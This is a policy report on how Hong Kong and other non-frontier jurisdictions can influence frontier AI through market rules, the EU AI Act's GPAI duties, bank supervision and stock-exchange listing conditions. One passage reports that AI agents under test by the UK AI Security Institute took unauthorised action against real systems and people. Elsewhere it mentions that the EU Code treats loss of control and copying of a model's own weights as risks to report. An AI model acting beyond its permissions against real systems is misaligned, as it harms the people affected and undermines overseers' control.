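# How Hong Kong and other jurisdictions outside the AI leaders can influence frontier AI policy

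## Who builds frontier AI and what other jurisdictions control

Frontier AI means the small, constantly changing group of the most capable general-purpose AI models. A general-purpose model can do many unrelated kinds of work, such as writing software, summarising a contract or operating a web browser, and other companies can build products on it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 made general-purpose AI (GPAI) a legal category, which includes frontier models.

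A few companies in the United States and mainland China train nearly all frontier AI models. Most of the world's regulators, stock exchanges, banks and users are elsewhere, and people disagree about how much those places can shape a technology they mainly buy. Hong Kong is unusual because it belongs to one of the two countries that dominate the field, yet it trains no frontier models and has its own courts, currency and financial regulators.

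### The companies and where they are

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also making their own models. In China, dozens of firms make competitive models, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek (which began as a side project at a hedge fund), Z.ai (a spin-off from Tsinghua University) and Meituan (a food-delivery company).

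According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, every model at the frontier of its capabilities index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by at least four months, and by seven on average. The commercial gap is wider. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

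The United States and China produce far more notable AI models than anywhere else. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. "Notable" is a loose standard, since a model can qualify by being widely cited. Training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, is even more concentrated. Poleg, charting Epoch AI's data in August 2026, found that the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated total.

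### Why the risks cross borders

Developers determine most of what a model can do during training, and every product built on the model inherits the result. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sexual imagery of children. The training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can generate it, but someone can then commit the offence wherever the model is available. The same applies to a model's ability to help someone make a chemical weapon or break into a bank's network.

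How much control a developer keeps after releasing a model depends on how it distributes the model. Users access a closed model over the internet through the developer's servers, so the developer can cut off a customer or a whole country. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can then download, alter and run the model, and nobody can recall it. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In hacking and cyber defence, the lag was six to seven months as of October. A dangerous capability that an American company keeps behind filters will therefore probably be available to download within a year, including in Hong Kong.

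Tests have also caused problems. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and two developers each disclosed that AI agents under test had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues.

### Which places count as outside

An outside jurisdiction is a country or territory with its own laws that is not a main centre of frontier AI development. Those with enough market, industrial or diplomatic power to influence others are often called middle powers. A hub is a jurisdiction whose influence comes from providing finance, law or regulation to firms based elsewhere. Hong Kong, Singapore and Dubai are the usual examples.

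The exact boundary is less obvious. In their survey of twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues used a compute threshold from California's frontier AI law, SB 53. They counted a jurisdiction as outside the frontier if no developer headquartered there had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This threshold is precise but a poor measure of who is at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max 1.5 × 10²⁵, and Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 4.2 × 10²⁴. Epoch labels the first two figures speculative, but if they are roughly right, OpenAI's 2025 flagship and two strong Chinese models all fall below the threshold. Relative capability and depth of industry are better tests, although they are vaguer and leave four cases hard to classify.

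France is the hardest case because of Mistral, a Paris company. In October 2026 Mistral launched Mistral Large 4, which it trained in its own European data centres. The model has a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), of which 49 billion are active at any one step. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token (a fragment of a word). If Mistral used 30 trillion tokens, which is in the range that Stanford HAI gives for leading models, training took 6 × 49 billion × 30 trillion, or roughly 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is far below California's threshold, but about the same as the Chinese models. Mistral Large 4 scored ahead of DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max on a combined index of coding ability. In a blind comparison by professional annotators, it came second of five, behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

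This report counts China as a main centre of frontier AI but leaves France out for now, mostly because China's industry is deeper. China has dozens of serious developers, and Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on Chinese chips. France has one developer of this rank, Mistral, which trained on 3,800 chips from Nvidia, an American company. Mistral also has less to spend. It announced in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* that it had raised €3 billion, while Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A couple more strong French releases could change this judgement.

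Canada's developer, Cohere, trains general-purpose models below the same compute threshold and markets them as sovereign AI, meaning AI capacity that foreign governments or firms cannot withdraw. In September 2026 Cohere signed a merger agreement with Aleph Alpha, a German developer. The combined company would keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). Regulators had not yet approved the deal when Potter (2026) reported it in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*. The merger would give Canada and Germany each a claim on the same developer, but it would not make either a frontier centre.

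The United Kingdom is home to frontier AI researchers at Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models and has its headquarters in London. Epoch AI's database therefore assigns Gemini to both the United States and the United Kingdom, while Stanford HAI counts DeepMind's work under Google. Stanford HAI's approach fits questions of control better, because British law governs DeepMind's London premises and staff, but its parent company in California can decide where to train a model and when to sell it. Britain therefore remains outside the group of AI leaders, though it has more direct contact with a frontier developer than any other jurisdiction outside that group.

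Hong Kong is hard to classify for a different reason than the other three, which are sovereign states with a developer that may or may not be big enough. Hong Kong has no such developer, but it is part of China. Under the Basic Law, the constitutional document in force since Britain handed the territory over in 1997, it keeps a common-law legal system with its own final court of appeal, issues its own dollar and regulates its own financial markets. How much freedom Beijing leaves these institutions in practice is contested. On paper, they are separate enough that Beijing's rules for AI services do not automatically apply in Hong Kong, and Hong Kong's rules do not apply across the border in Shenzhen.

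Five Hong Kong bodies matter most here:

- The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) supervises banks and maintains the Hong Kong dollar's link to the US dollar; since 2024 it has also run a "sandbox" in which banks try out generative AI under controlled conditions.
- The Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) licenses brokers, fund managers and advisers, and in November 2024 it set out how they should manage the risks of AI language models, including models they buy from others.
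- The Stock Exchange of Hong Kong decides which companies may list their shares there, mainland AI developers among them, and writes the listing rules, subject to the SFC's approval.
- The Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data enforces the territory's data protection law, and in 2025 reported on AI use at 60 local organisations without finding a breach.
- The Digital Policy Office handles the government's digital policy and publishes AI guidelines that private companies are free to ignore.

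None of them licenses AI developers as such. As of spring 2026, Hong Kong had no dedicated AI law, according to the law firm HSF Kramer; regulators applied existing laws in areas such as privacy, copyright and finance. Other jurisdictions also influence Hong Kong. *Global AI Governance Frameworks*, a survey of the field by the local newsletter AI Safety HK, says the city relies on American-built tools, encounters European rules through its clients and investors, and takes more and more of its research priorities from the mainland.

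### What outsiders have to work with

Jurisdictions outside the AI leaders have little money for training models by comparison. In 2025 Hong Kong's government committed HK$1 billion, about US$128 million, to a new AI research institute. That is a little over 1% of what Anthropic spent on computing in a single quarter. Chatham House, the London policy institute, concludes that most countries cannot achieve complete technological independence but can have some control and leverage.

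The most familiar source of leverage is a consumer market. A developer that wants European customers has a reason to listen to European regulators, though the reason is weaker for smaller markets. Financial supervisors oversee fewer companies but have more power over them, because a bank that ignores its supervisor can lose its licence. They influence frontier developers only indirectly, through what they allow banks to buy. Capital provides direct leverage, because a stock exchange or state investment fund deals with the developer itself when the developer wants a listing or an investment.

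Other assets are less tangible. A legal system that foreigners trust can provide contracts, courts and arbitration for agreements between parties who would not accept each other's judges. A city or country can also host meetings, as France did with the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. A government skilled at testing AI models, as Britain is through its AI Security Institute, can tell developers things they may not already know.

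TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing them. A stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers is called a chokepoint, because one supplier can hold up everyone downstream. Control over the chip chokepoints is the strongest leverage available to any jurisdiction outside the AI leaders, but very few have it, and Hong Kong is not among them. Meituan's use of Chinese chips also suggests that this leverage may weaken against China.

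### Three kinds of influence

A regulator outside the leading AI jurisdictions may influence what developers build, the terms on which they release it, or how people in its own jurisdiction use it. Success at one of these is poor evidence of success at another. Arguments about outside influence often go wrong because the two sides are talking about different kinds.

A government influences what is built when it changes whether a company trains a model, what data the company uses, which capabilities the model has or how much safety work the company does. Mistral trained Mistral Large 4 on text in more than 160 languages, including every official language of the European Union. A government would have influenced what is built if it had caused a developer to do that, or to remove knowledge useful for making weapons. Most people mean this kind of influence when they talk about "shaping frontier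 AI", and it is the hardest kind to achieve from outside.

Influencing release and access changes who gets a capability, when, and with what restrictions, but not the capability itself. Mistral first offered its model through its own servers on 6 October. While it prepared to publish the weights, it let selected partners and state authorities test a version with looser moderation and stronger cyber capabilities. Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported that anyone could download the model by the end of the month. A government might try to affect each of these decisions, but most of the opportunity was gone once the model was available to download.

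Restrictions of this kind can matter as much as ability. In one test a model must reproduce a real software flaw and then repair it. Mistral Large 4 scores 82%, the highest of any model. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero, and the cause is refusals, not a lack of skill. (The boundary with what is built does blur here, since developers train some refusals into the model.)

Influence over how AI is used at home is the most common kind and by far the easiest. The HKMA can tell a Hong Kong bank how to supervise a chatbot, no matter who made it. In March 2026, the Privacy Commissioner warned about the privacy risks of OpenClaw, an AI agent, without needing permission from anyone abroad. Such measures may protect people well, but they do not necessarily affect developers in San Francisco or Hangzhou.

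One kind of influence can lead to another. If enough banks in enough places refuse to buy a model without a certain safeguard, its developer may decide to build the safeguard in for everyone. Whether companies respond this way needs separate evidence. In a related point about law, Schwab and colleagues say that duties on those who develop a model and duties on those who deploy it cannot simply substitute for each other.

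There are five views on how much outsiders can achieve. The most established is that a large market's rules affect developers abroad. Some people expect more from financial regulators and investors, who can attach conditions to funding and to business with banks. Others think hubs such as Hong Kong can do most by hosting talks and testing models. A fourth group thinks outsiders will have influence only when many of them apply pressure together. Sceptics think none of this will steer frontier development. Much of the disagreement is about whether foreign rules change the model or only the developer's paperwork, whether finance has changed anything that frontier developers do, how free Hong Kong is to act, and whether an outside jurisdiction could withstand retaliation or the loss of access to the models.

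## The case that market rules reach developers abroad

A developer that sells to people in Europe has to follow European law for those sales, even if all its staff and computers are in California. Governments have long set conditions like this for imported cars, toys and medicines. A more ambitious claim is that a large market's rules also change what a company sells elsewhere, because one product is usually cheaper to make than two. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the Brussels effect and argued in *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012) that the European Union could spread its standards around the world without treaties or other governments' cooperation. If the same holds for AI, a jurisdiction with enough customers can influence frontier models without having a frontier developer of its own.

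### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions that must all hold for a market's rules to have this effect.

Three of the conditions concern the jurisdiction. Its consumer market must be so large and uniform that global companies cannot afford to skip it. It must have regulatory capacity, meaning institutions with the expertise and legal powers to write workable rules and punish breaches. It must also be willing to set strict rules, because a company that already meets a tougher standard elsewhere has nothing to change. The United States has the market and the agencies, but in Bradford's account it has mostly lacked the will to set such rules since the early 1990s.

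The remaining two conditions concern what the jurisdiction regulates. One is that the target cannot move away. Europeans will not move abroad to get a chatbot with fewer safeguards, so a company must serve them in Europe. Investors, however, can move their money to another financial centre if the rules become a burden.

The last condition for the Brussels effect is non-divisibility, which means that it is hard for a firm to follow a rule in one market and ignore it in others. Sometimes the obstacle is legal. Two global companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another, so the strictest competition authority in effect decides for everyone. Sometimes it is technical, as when a firm cannot easily separate its data systems by country. Running two production lines may also sacrifice economies of scale. Some companies could split their products but would rather not tell customers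 outside Europe that their interests count for less.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, add that an industry has to be global for market rules to spread abroad. EU chemicals regulation spread widely because chemical companies sell across borders, while EU metals regulation did not because hardly any metal producers were international enough to apply the rules elsewhere.

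Bradford also distinguishes between a de facto effect, in which companies voluntarily apply the strict rule abroad, and a de jure effect, in which foreign governments write similar rules into law. Local companies that already comply sometimes lobby for those laws.

### The precedent in data protection

The usual precedent is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in 2018. It covers organisations anywhere in the world that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour.

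Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 study which found that 58% of popular websites gave American users two of the GDPR's main rights, to have their data erased and to take it to another service. California passed a similar law in 2018, which may be partly responsible. The GDPR also spread through supply chains. Microsoft required all its suppliers to comply with it, and multinational clients pressed Australian software firms with no European customers to do the same.

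Governments followed too. A 2012 study checked 33 privacy laws from outside Europe for ten distinctive features of the EU's earlier data protection directive, from 1995, and found at least seven in 19 of the laws. Part of the attraction was commercial, because the EU lets personal data flow more freely to countries whose protection it judges adequate. Japan raised its standards, and the EU then judged them adequate. Even ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), a hostile paper from a Washington think tank, accepts that governments copied European privacy standards partly to keep their market access. It objects that the people affected had no say.

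There are counterexamples, even in the best case for the Brussels effect. When WhatsApp made users accept a new privacy policy in January 2021, it found it worthwhile to treat Europeans differently, and applied some of the most criticised parts only outside Europe.

Siegmann and Anderljung also warn against relying too heavily on the analogy with the GDPR. Companies collect data early in making a digital product, so following two data policies can mean building two systems from the start. The GDPR also claims authority over more foreign activity than the AI Act does. Both features helped the GDPR spread, and an AI rule may have neither.

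### A developer's choice, with numbers

When a jurisdiction adopts a strict rule, a developer has to decide whether to stay in that market. If it stays, it has to decide whether to apply the rule everywhere or make a separate version of its product for that market.

Suppose a government demands a new safeguard. Applying it everywhere would cost the developer $100 million a year, including any sales it loses elsewhere because the product is slower or more restrictive. Building and maintaining a separate version for that government's market would cost $300 million a year. The developer makes $2 billion a year in profit from a large market and $50 million from a small one. These figures are invented. The table shows what the developer would earn from each market after paying for compliance, if only that market had the rule.

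| Market with the rule | Apply it everywhere | Make a separate version | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large ($2 billion profit) | $1.9 billion | $1.7 billion | $0 |
| Small ($50 million profit) | −$50 million | −$250 million | $0 |

The developer complies everywhere with a safeguard rule set by a large market, so users in countries with no such rule get the safeguard as well. If a small market sets the rule, the developer leaves, and that market's residents lose the product with no effect on users elsewhere.

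Now suppose a separate version costs only $10 million. The developer makes one for the large market, because it then earns $1.99 billion instead of $1.9 billion. It also makes one for the small market, where it still earns $40 million. The small market's residents benefit from having both the product and the safeguard, but neither government has influenced anything beyond its borders.

A developer therefore stays if the market is large enough, but the rule protects people elsewhere only if making a separate version for that market is too expensive. This is why Bradford says the fifth condition is the most important in the theory.

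The example also suggests that a small jurisdiction can safely copy a large market's rule. Once that rule has led the developer to install the safeguard everywhere, meeting the same requirement in the small market costs almost nothing extra, so the developer would stay and keep its $50 million. But the small jurisdiction cannot add much to the rule. If its own version required another $60 million of work, the developer would leave.

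### How well AI fits

When the AI Act was still a draft, Siegmann and Anderljung expected parts of it to have a de facto effect. They put the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more. A few multinational companies dominated the industry, which also made the effect more likely, since large firms can spread the fixed cost of compliance over many customers.

Their most useful idea for frontier models is early forking, which means splitting a system into separate versions for different markets at an early stage of development. Developers design a system, collect data, train a model, fine-tune it (further training that adjusts a finished model), test it and turn it into a product. A rule that affects a late stage is easy to confine to one market. Tesla, for example, used a software update to restrict its Autopilot driver assistance in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A developer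 can just as easily show only Europeans a notice that they are talking to a chatbot. But following a rule about training data in only one market may require training a second model from the beginning.

The cost of that second model has risen sharply. In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung used OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost an estimated $4.6 million to train, as their example of an expensive system. Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 was about two thousand times that, although it covered far more than one training run. No developer would willingly repeat a frontier training run to satisfy one regulator. It would either train the model once to the strict standard or look for a way to comply at a later stage.

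At later stages, a developer can vary a model by country, either by fine-tuning it to refuse certain requests or by filtering its inputs and outputs. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore predicted a de facto effect only for some general-purpose models, depending partly on whether compliance would require changes to training. The case for market rules is strongest where a government regulates how a developer trains, tests and secures a model, and weakest where it regulates what users see.

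### What the EU requires of general-purpose AI developers

The final AI Act requires all GPAI developers to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, and have a policy for complying with copyright law. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

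The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. On Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max exceed the Act's threshold, while Kimi K2 Thinking is under it. Mistral Large 4, at roughly 9 × 10²⁴, would fall just short. A developer above the threshold can still argue that its model does not pose systemic risk.

A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. Regulators assume that a developer who follows it is complying with the Act, while other developers have to prove compliance in their own way. The European Commission says that the chapters on transparency and copyright are for all GPAI developers, and the safety and security chapter is for the few with the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting say they had only 5 to 15 companies in mind, in a statement published with the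 Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text. They warned that hundreds of models might pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years, and urged the Commission to keep the duties focused on the frontier.

A developer that signs the safety chapter commits to a sequence of work that begins well before release:

1. It writes a safety framework that defines measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model has not yet reached, and says what protections each level requires. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gets an unredacted copy.
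2. It identifies the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.
3. It tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art, then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is.
4. It decides whether the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error. If they are not, it must add protections and reassess the model before going ahead, and hold back, restrict or withdraw the model where necessary.
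5. It sends the AI Office a report by the time the model goes on sale, explaining why the risks are acceptable and including the test results and random samples of the model's output. For its most capable models, it generally updates the report at least every six months.

The duties continue after release. The developer must give outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety restrictions, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. It must also report serious incidents within two days if the model was involved in seriously disrupting critical infrastructure, five days if it was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach (including copying its own weights out of the company), and ten days if it was involved in a death.

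Much of this is hard to confine to Europe. A company has one set of weights to protect from theft. If tests for European regulators reveal that a model can help design a pathogen, the company also knows this about the model it sells elsewhere. Some protections the Code suggests, such as removing dangerous material from training data, happen so early in development that making a second version without them would be very expensive. Schwab and colleagues cite one argument that the Code will become its signatories' worldwide baseline for this reason. They also cite a contrary argument that developers can handle most AI compliance separately in each market, by keeping the same model and changing the documents.

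The EU can impose serious penalties on developers that breach these duties. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and fine developers, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The power to restrict a model's sale matters more for the Brussels effect, because a developer can pay a fine and keep selling, but a ban would cost it all its European profit, which is $2 billion in the example above.

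Capacity is the condition the EU meets least well. The drafting experts wanted an AI safety unit of 100 people, but Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported a model evaluation unit of 36. The AI Office has at least begun work, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

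### South Korea and Japan ask for less

South Korea and Japan are rich countries with tens of millions of AI users, and both have passed national AI laws, but neither has tried to do what the EU is doing.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is the stricter of the two. It requires developers of very large models to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to have a system for handling safety incidents. Foreign companies above a certain size must appoint a representative in the country. But the compute threshold is 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and on Epoch AI's estimates neither GPT-5 nor Qwen3-Max would reach it. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about US$20,000), a trivial amount for a frontier developer, and the government said it would wait at least a year before imposing any fines.

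Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 imposes no fines. It asks companies to cooperate with government policy and allows the government to investigate harmful uses and offer guidance. AI Safety HK groups Japan with Singapore at the voluntary end of Asian regulation and treats South Korea, China and Vietnam as the exceptions moving towards stricter rules.

The two laws may still be sensible, because both governments want to attract AI investment and such light requirements give developers no reason to leave. But the laws fail Bradford's third condition. A developer that already complies with the EU's rules has little to change for South Korea or Japan. The pattern extends beyond these two countries. Across the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues surveyed, only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and only the EU legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

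So far, the case for market rules covers only one market, and some people think it is too late for the strategy to work even there. Anton Leicht, a critic of the strategy, argues that rules like these spread when few people were paying attention, which is no longer true of AI.

### Why Hong Kong cannot use this route

Hong Kong has about 7.5 million people, a sixtieth of the EU's 450 million. If profits were proportional to population, the developer in the example, which earns $2 billion in Europe, would earn about $33 million in Hong Kong. Doubling that to allow for Hong Kong's higher incomes gives $67 million, still well below the $100 million cost of applying the safeguard everywhere, so the developer would leave. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Hong Kong when it launched the product in 2022, before the city had imposed any requirements on it.

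Chinese developers have more reason to stay, but Hong Kong's consumers add very little to their home market. They may also find it easy to treat the city separately. Siegmann and Anderljung note that a company already selling different versions in different places can add another difference cheaply, and that many global firms already had a separate product for mainland China. A Chinese developer with one version for the mainland and another for overseas could probably adjust the overseas version for Hong Kong without changing either model.

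Hong Kong also falls short on other conditions, as it has no AI regulator and no strict AI rules to export. It could still copy the EU, whose Code already requires signatories to write safety frameworks and model reports. Hong Kong could ask for the same documents as a condition of, say, government purchases. This would be little extra work for developers, though they might worry about confidentiality. The city's officials would learn more about the models its residents use, but the EU would still have decided what the developers had to do.

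Hong Kong's market power is mainly in finance, where its banks and stock exchange do far more business than a city its size needs. Bradford's fourth condition is a reason for caution here too, because money can leave a jurisdiction much more easily than consumers can.

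## The case that financial regulators and investors can set conditions

People who expect finance to influence frontier AI point out that banks need a licence to operate and AI developers need money to train models. Financial supervisors can influence developers only through the banks that buy their models, while stock exchanges, insurers and state investment funds can refuse to deal with a developer until it accepts their terms.

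### Banks pass duties on to their suppliers

Prudential supervision is oversight of banks and insurers meant to keep them and the financial system sound. It extends to the services they buy, because a supplier's breakdown can stop a bank's payments as easily as a fault in the bank's own computers. A supervisor's demand could reach an AI developer as follows:

1. The supervisor tells banks that they are responsible for whatever an AI model does on their behalf.
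2. A bank cannot see inside a closed model, so it asks the developer for evidence, such as test results, and for warning before the model changes.
3. The bank writes these promises into its contract, perhaps with a right to audit the developer or to leave.
4. The supervisor examines the bank and penalises it if its controls are poor.
5. The developer gets the same request from many banks and decides to change its standard terms, or the product itself.

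The regulator binds only the bank. The developer owes its duties to the bank under their contract, and the last step is a commercial decision that nobody can force the developer to make.

Hong Kong has the early steps in place for brokers and fund managers. The SFC's circular of November 2024 covers any firm that offers services using an AI language model. According to DataGuidance, a legal information service, it applies whether the firm, its parent group or an outside supplier built the model, and whether or not the model is open source. Kennedy and Wong's *Hong Kong's Policy Statement on Responsible Application of Artificial Intelligence* lists the circular's four principles as senior management oversight, management of model risk, cybersecurity and data protection, and management of outside suppliers. Firms must vet suppliers thoroughly before choosing one and be able to suspend a model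 after a security breach, according to Linklaters' *Key implications of Hong Kong's new SFC circular on GenAI language models*. The strictest duties apply to high-risk uses, such as giving clients investment advice. A&O Shearman's *Hong Kong SFC issues circular on the use of generative AI* advises firms to revise both existing and new contracts with AI suppliers, and it is through these contracts that the requirements would reach a developer. The SFC can fine a licensed firm for misconduct or take away its licence, but it has no such power over the firm's AI supplier.

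The HKMA has moved more gradually with banks. In 2024 it issued non-binding guidelines that made boards accountable for AI-driven decisions, according to Shen's *Hong Kong issues generative AI guidelines to banks to avoid bias*. Most banks were then using ready-made AI from outside suppliers. By October 2025, 75% of the banks in an HKMA survey had built AI into their operations, up from 59% in 2022, according to the HKMA's *Transformation of Hong Kong's Banking Sector under "Fintech 2025"* (2025).

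On 15 October 2026 the HKMA published a framework named ART, for accountability, resilience and trust. Its deputy chief executive, Arthur Yuen, said the framework would give banks a clear basis for developing and deploying AI responsibly, according to 卢 (2026), *香港金管局出台AI监管框架 推动银行业负责任运用AI*. The HKMA had just finished the technical tests in the second round of its sandbox, where over 60% of the uses that banks tried involved agents, AI systems that plan and carry out a series of steps. Two weeks later Paul Chan, Hong Kong's Financial Secretary, said that an AI agent can perform a task but the institution that deploys it keeps the regulatory responsibility, according to Now Finance. An HKMA enforcement chief had already said in January that the authority would never accept a bank's excuse that the machine caused the problem, according to The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using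 AI says HKMA* (2026).

Such statements give banks a strong reason to ask suppliers for guarantees, and the HKMA already has ways to check on banks. The HKMA's *Banking Stability* describes 38 meetings with banks' boards, board committees and independent directors, as well as on-site examinations of how banks manage risks such as credit and liquidity. It also lists technology and cyber resilience as a continuing priority.

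Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), proposed guidelines in November 2025 that would have every financial institution keep an inventory of the AI it uses and rate each use by its possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. Riskier uses would need stronger controls, including for models the institution bought from someone else. MAS guidelines are not law, but MAS considers how well a firm follows them when it assesses the firm's overall risk, so a bank that ignores them can expect closer supervision. Cheng (2026), in *Hong Kong and Singapore step up AI push in financial services*, described both cities as still developing their rules in October 2026 while competing for AI investment.

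A supervisor's requirements for banks may not reach AI developers. A bank that downloads an open-weight model may have no contract with the developer, so the requirements stop with the bank. This matters in Hong Kong, where many of the available Chinese models have open weights. Other banks get a developer's model through a cloud company, which adds another contract between the bank and the developer. A small bank is also unlikely to get OpenAI or Google to change their standard terms. *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* (Lai, 2026) reports that the industry welcomed the HKMA's latest paper on agents but that smaller banks may struggle with model governance. Hong Kong's largest banks are better placed to pass requirements on to developers. HSBC operates in dozens of countries and would rather have one group-wide contract than many local ones, so a term it needs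 in Hong Kong could also apply to its offices elsewhere.

### Europe and Britain can supervise suppliers directly

The EU and the UK can get around the weak bargaining position of individual banks because they have given their financial regulators powers over critical third parties. These are suppliers that so many financial firms depend on that a failure could threaten the whole system.

The EU's powers come from the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. EU financial authorities decide which technology suppliers are critical, based on how many financial firms use them, for what, and how easily the firms could switch. One authority becomes the supplier's lead overseer. It can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes, and it can fine a supplier that withholds information up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day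 of delay. A supplier may reject a recommendation if it explains why. But it has a strong reason to comply, because national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the service until the supplier fixes the problem.

The first EU list, in November 2025, had 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft and companies such as IBM and Bloomberg. It did not include OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company whose main business is developing models. But Google sells its Gemini models to businesses through its designated cloud company, so the overseer could ask about Gemini where banks depend on it. Its questions would mostly be about outages and security.

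In Britain, the Treasury chooses which suppliers the rules cover, and the Bank of England and two other regulators supervise them. The rules took effect in January 2025. A year later the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and a House of Commons committee urged it to name the critical AI and cloud suppliers by the end of 2026.

A designation would let a regulator oversee a developer directly instead of through a bank, but its purpose would still be to keep banks running. The regulator would want to know how quickly the developer could restore a failed service, and would have little reason to ask whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

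Hong Kong works through the banks instead. The HKMA's *Operational Resilience* (2026) confirms that by the end of May every bank had identified its critical operations and decided how much disruption to each it could tolerate. A bank that runs one of these operations on an AI model therefore has to plan for losing the model. The HKMA (2026) is also preparing a framework for testing how banks respond to and recover from a cyber breach, with a trial run due in late 2026. These measures encourage banks to keep a second supplier ready, which makes it easier for them to leave a developer that refuses their terms.

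### A stock exchange can set terms for the developer

Listing rules, the conditions a company must meet to sell shares on a stock exchange, bind the developer itself. In Hong Kong the exchange enforces them, the Securities and Futures Commission can object to a listing, and the investment banks that sponsor the company must investigate it before investors see the prospectus. The Chinese developers Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and MiniMax went through this process before listing in January 2026.

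Hong Kong made such listings easier in March 2023, when the exchange added Chapter 18C to its rules. The chapter lets technology companies, including AI companies, list before they make a profit. A company with annual revenue of at least HK$250 million (about US$32 million) counts as commercial. One with less revenue must have a higher market value and a credible plan to reach that revenue. Both must devote a minimum share of their spending to research and development and already have experienced investors, but none of these requirements concerns the safety of a company's models.

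Hong Kong's stock exchange already applies a safety test to some biotechnology listings. Under Chapter 18A of its listing rules, a biotechnology company with no revenue generally has to show that a product has passed its first human trials and that a drug regulator does not object to the next stage. The exchange relies on regulators in the United States, Europe or China, whose decisions investors already trust, instead of testing drugs itself. A similar chapter for AI would need a body that investors trust to assess models. The closest candidate is the EU's AI Office, which receives developers' safety reports but does not certify their models.

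Disclosure rules are less demanding and need no outside judge. A Hong Kong prospectus must disclose material risks to investors, and the people responsible for a false one can be sued and prosecuted. After listing, a company must promptly publish inside information, meaning specific facts that would probably move its share price. A serious accident involving a developer's main model could qualify under existing law. The exchange could go further and require developers to publish a safety framework and report each year on whether they followed it. This would make it easier to prove that a developer had broken its promises, though it would not by itself make the developer safer.

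The exchange cannot ask for too much, because companies can list elsewhere. Suppose a developer plans to sell shares worth $600 million in Hong Kong, and the exchange imposes a safety condition that costs $20 million, leaving the developer with $580 million. If investors on the next-best exchange would pay 5% less, the developer would raise only $570 million there, so it would accept Hong Kong's condition. If they would pay only 2% less, it would raise $588 million, so it would list there instead and Hong Kong would lose both the business and the safeguard.

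With these invented figures, the condition works only if Hong Kong's price advantage exceeds $20 million ÷ $600 million, or 3.3%. A $3 million outside audit would need an advantage of just 0.5%. If the $20 million were an annual cost and the developer looked five years ahead, the required advantage would be almost 17%. An exchange can therefore probably insist on audits and disclosure, but demanding a different training method would send the company elsewhere. The exchange's owner is also a for-profit company that earns listing fees, so it has its own reasons to avoid conditions that might drive companies away.

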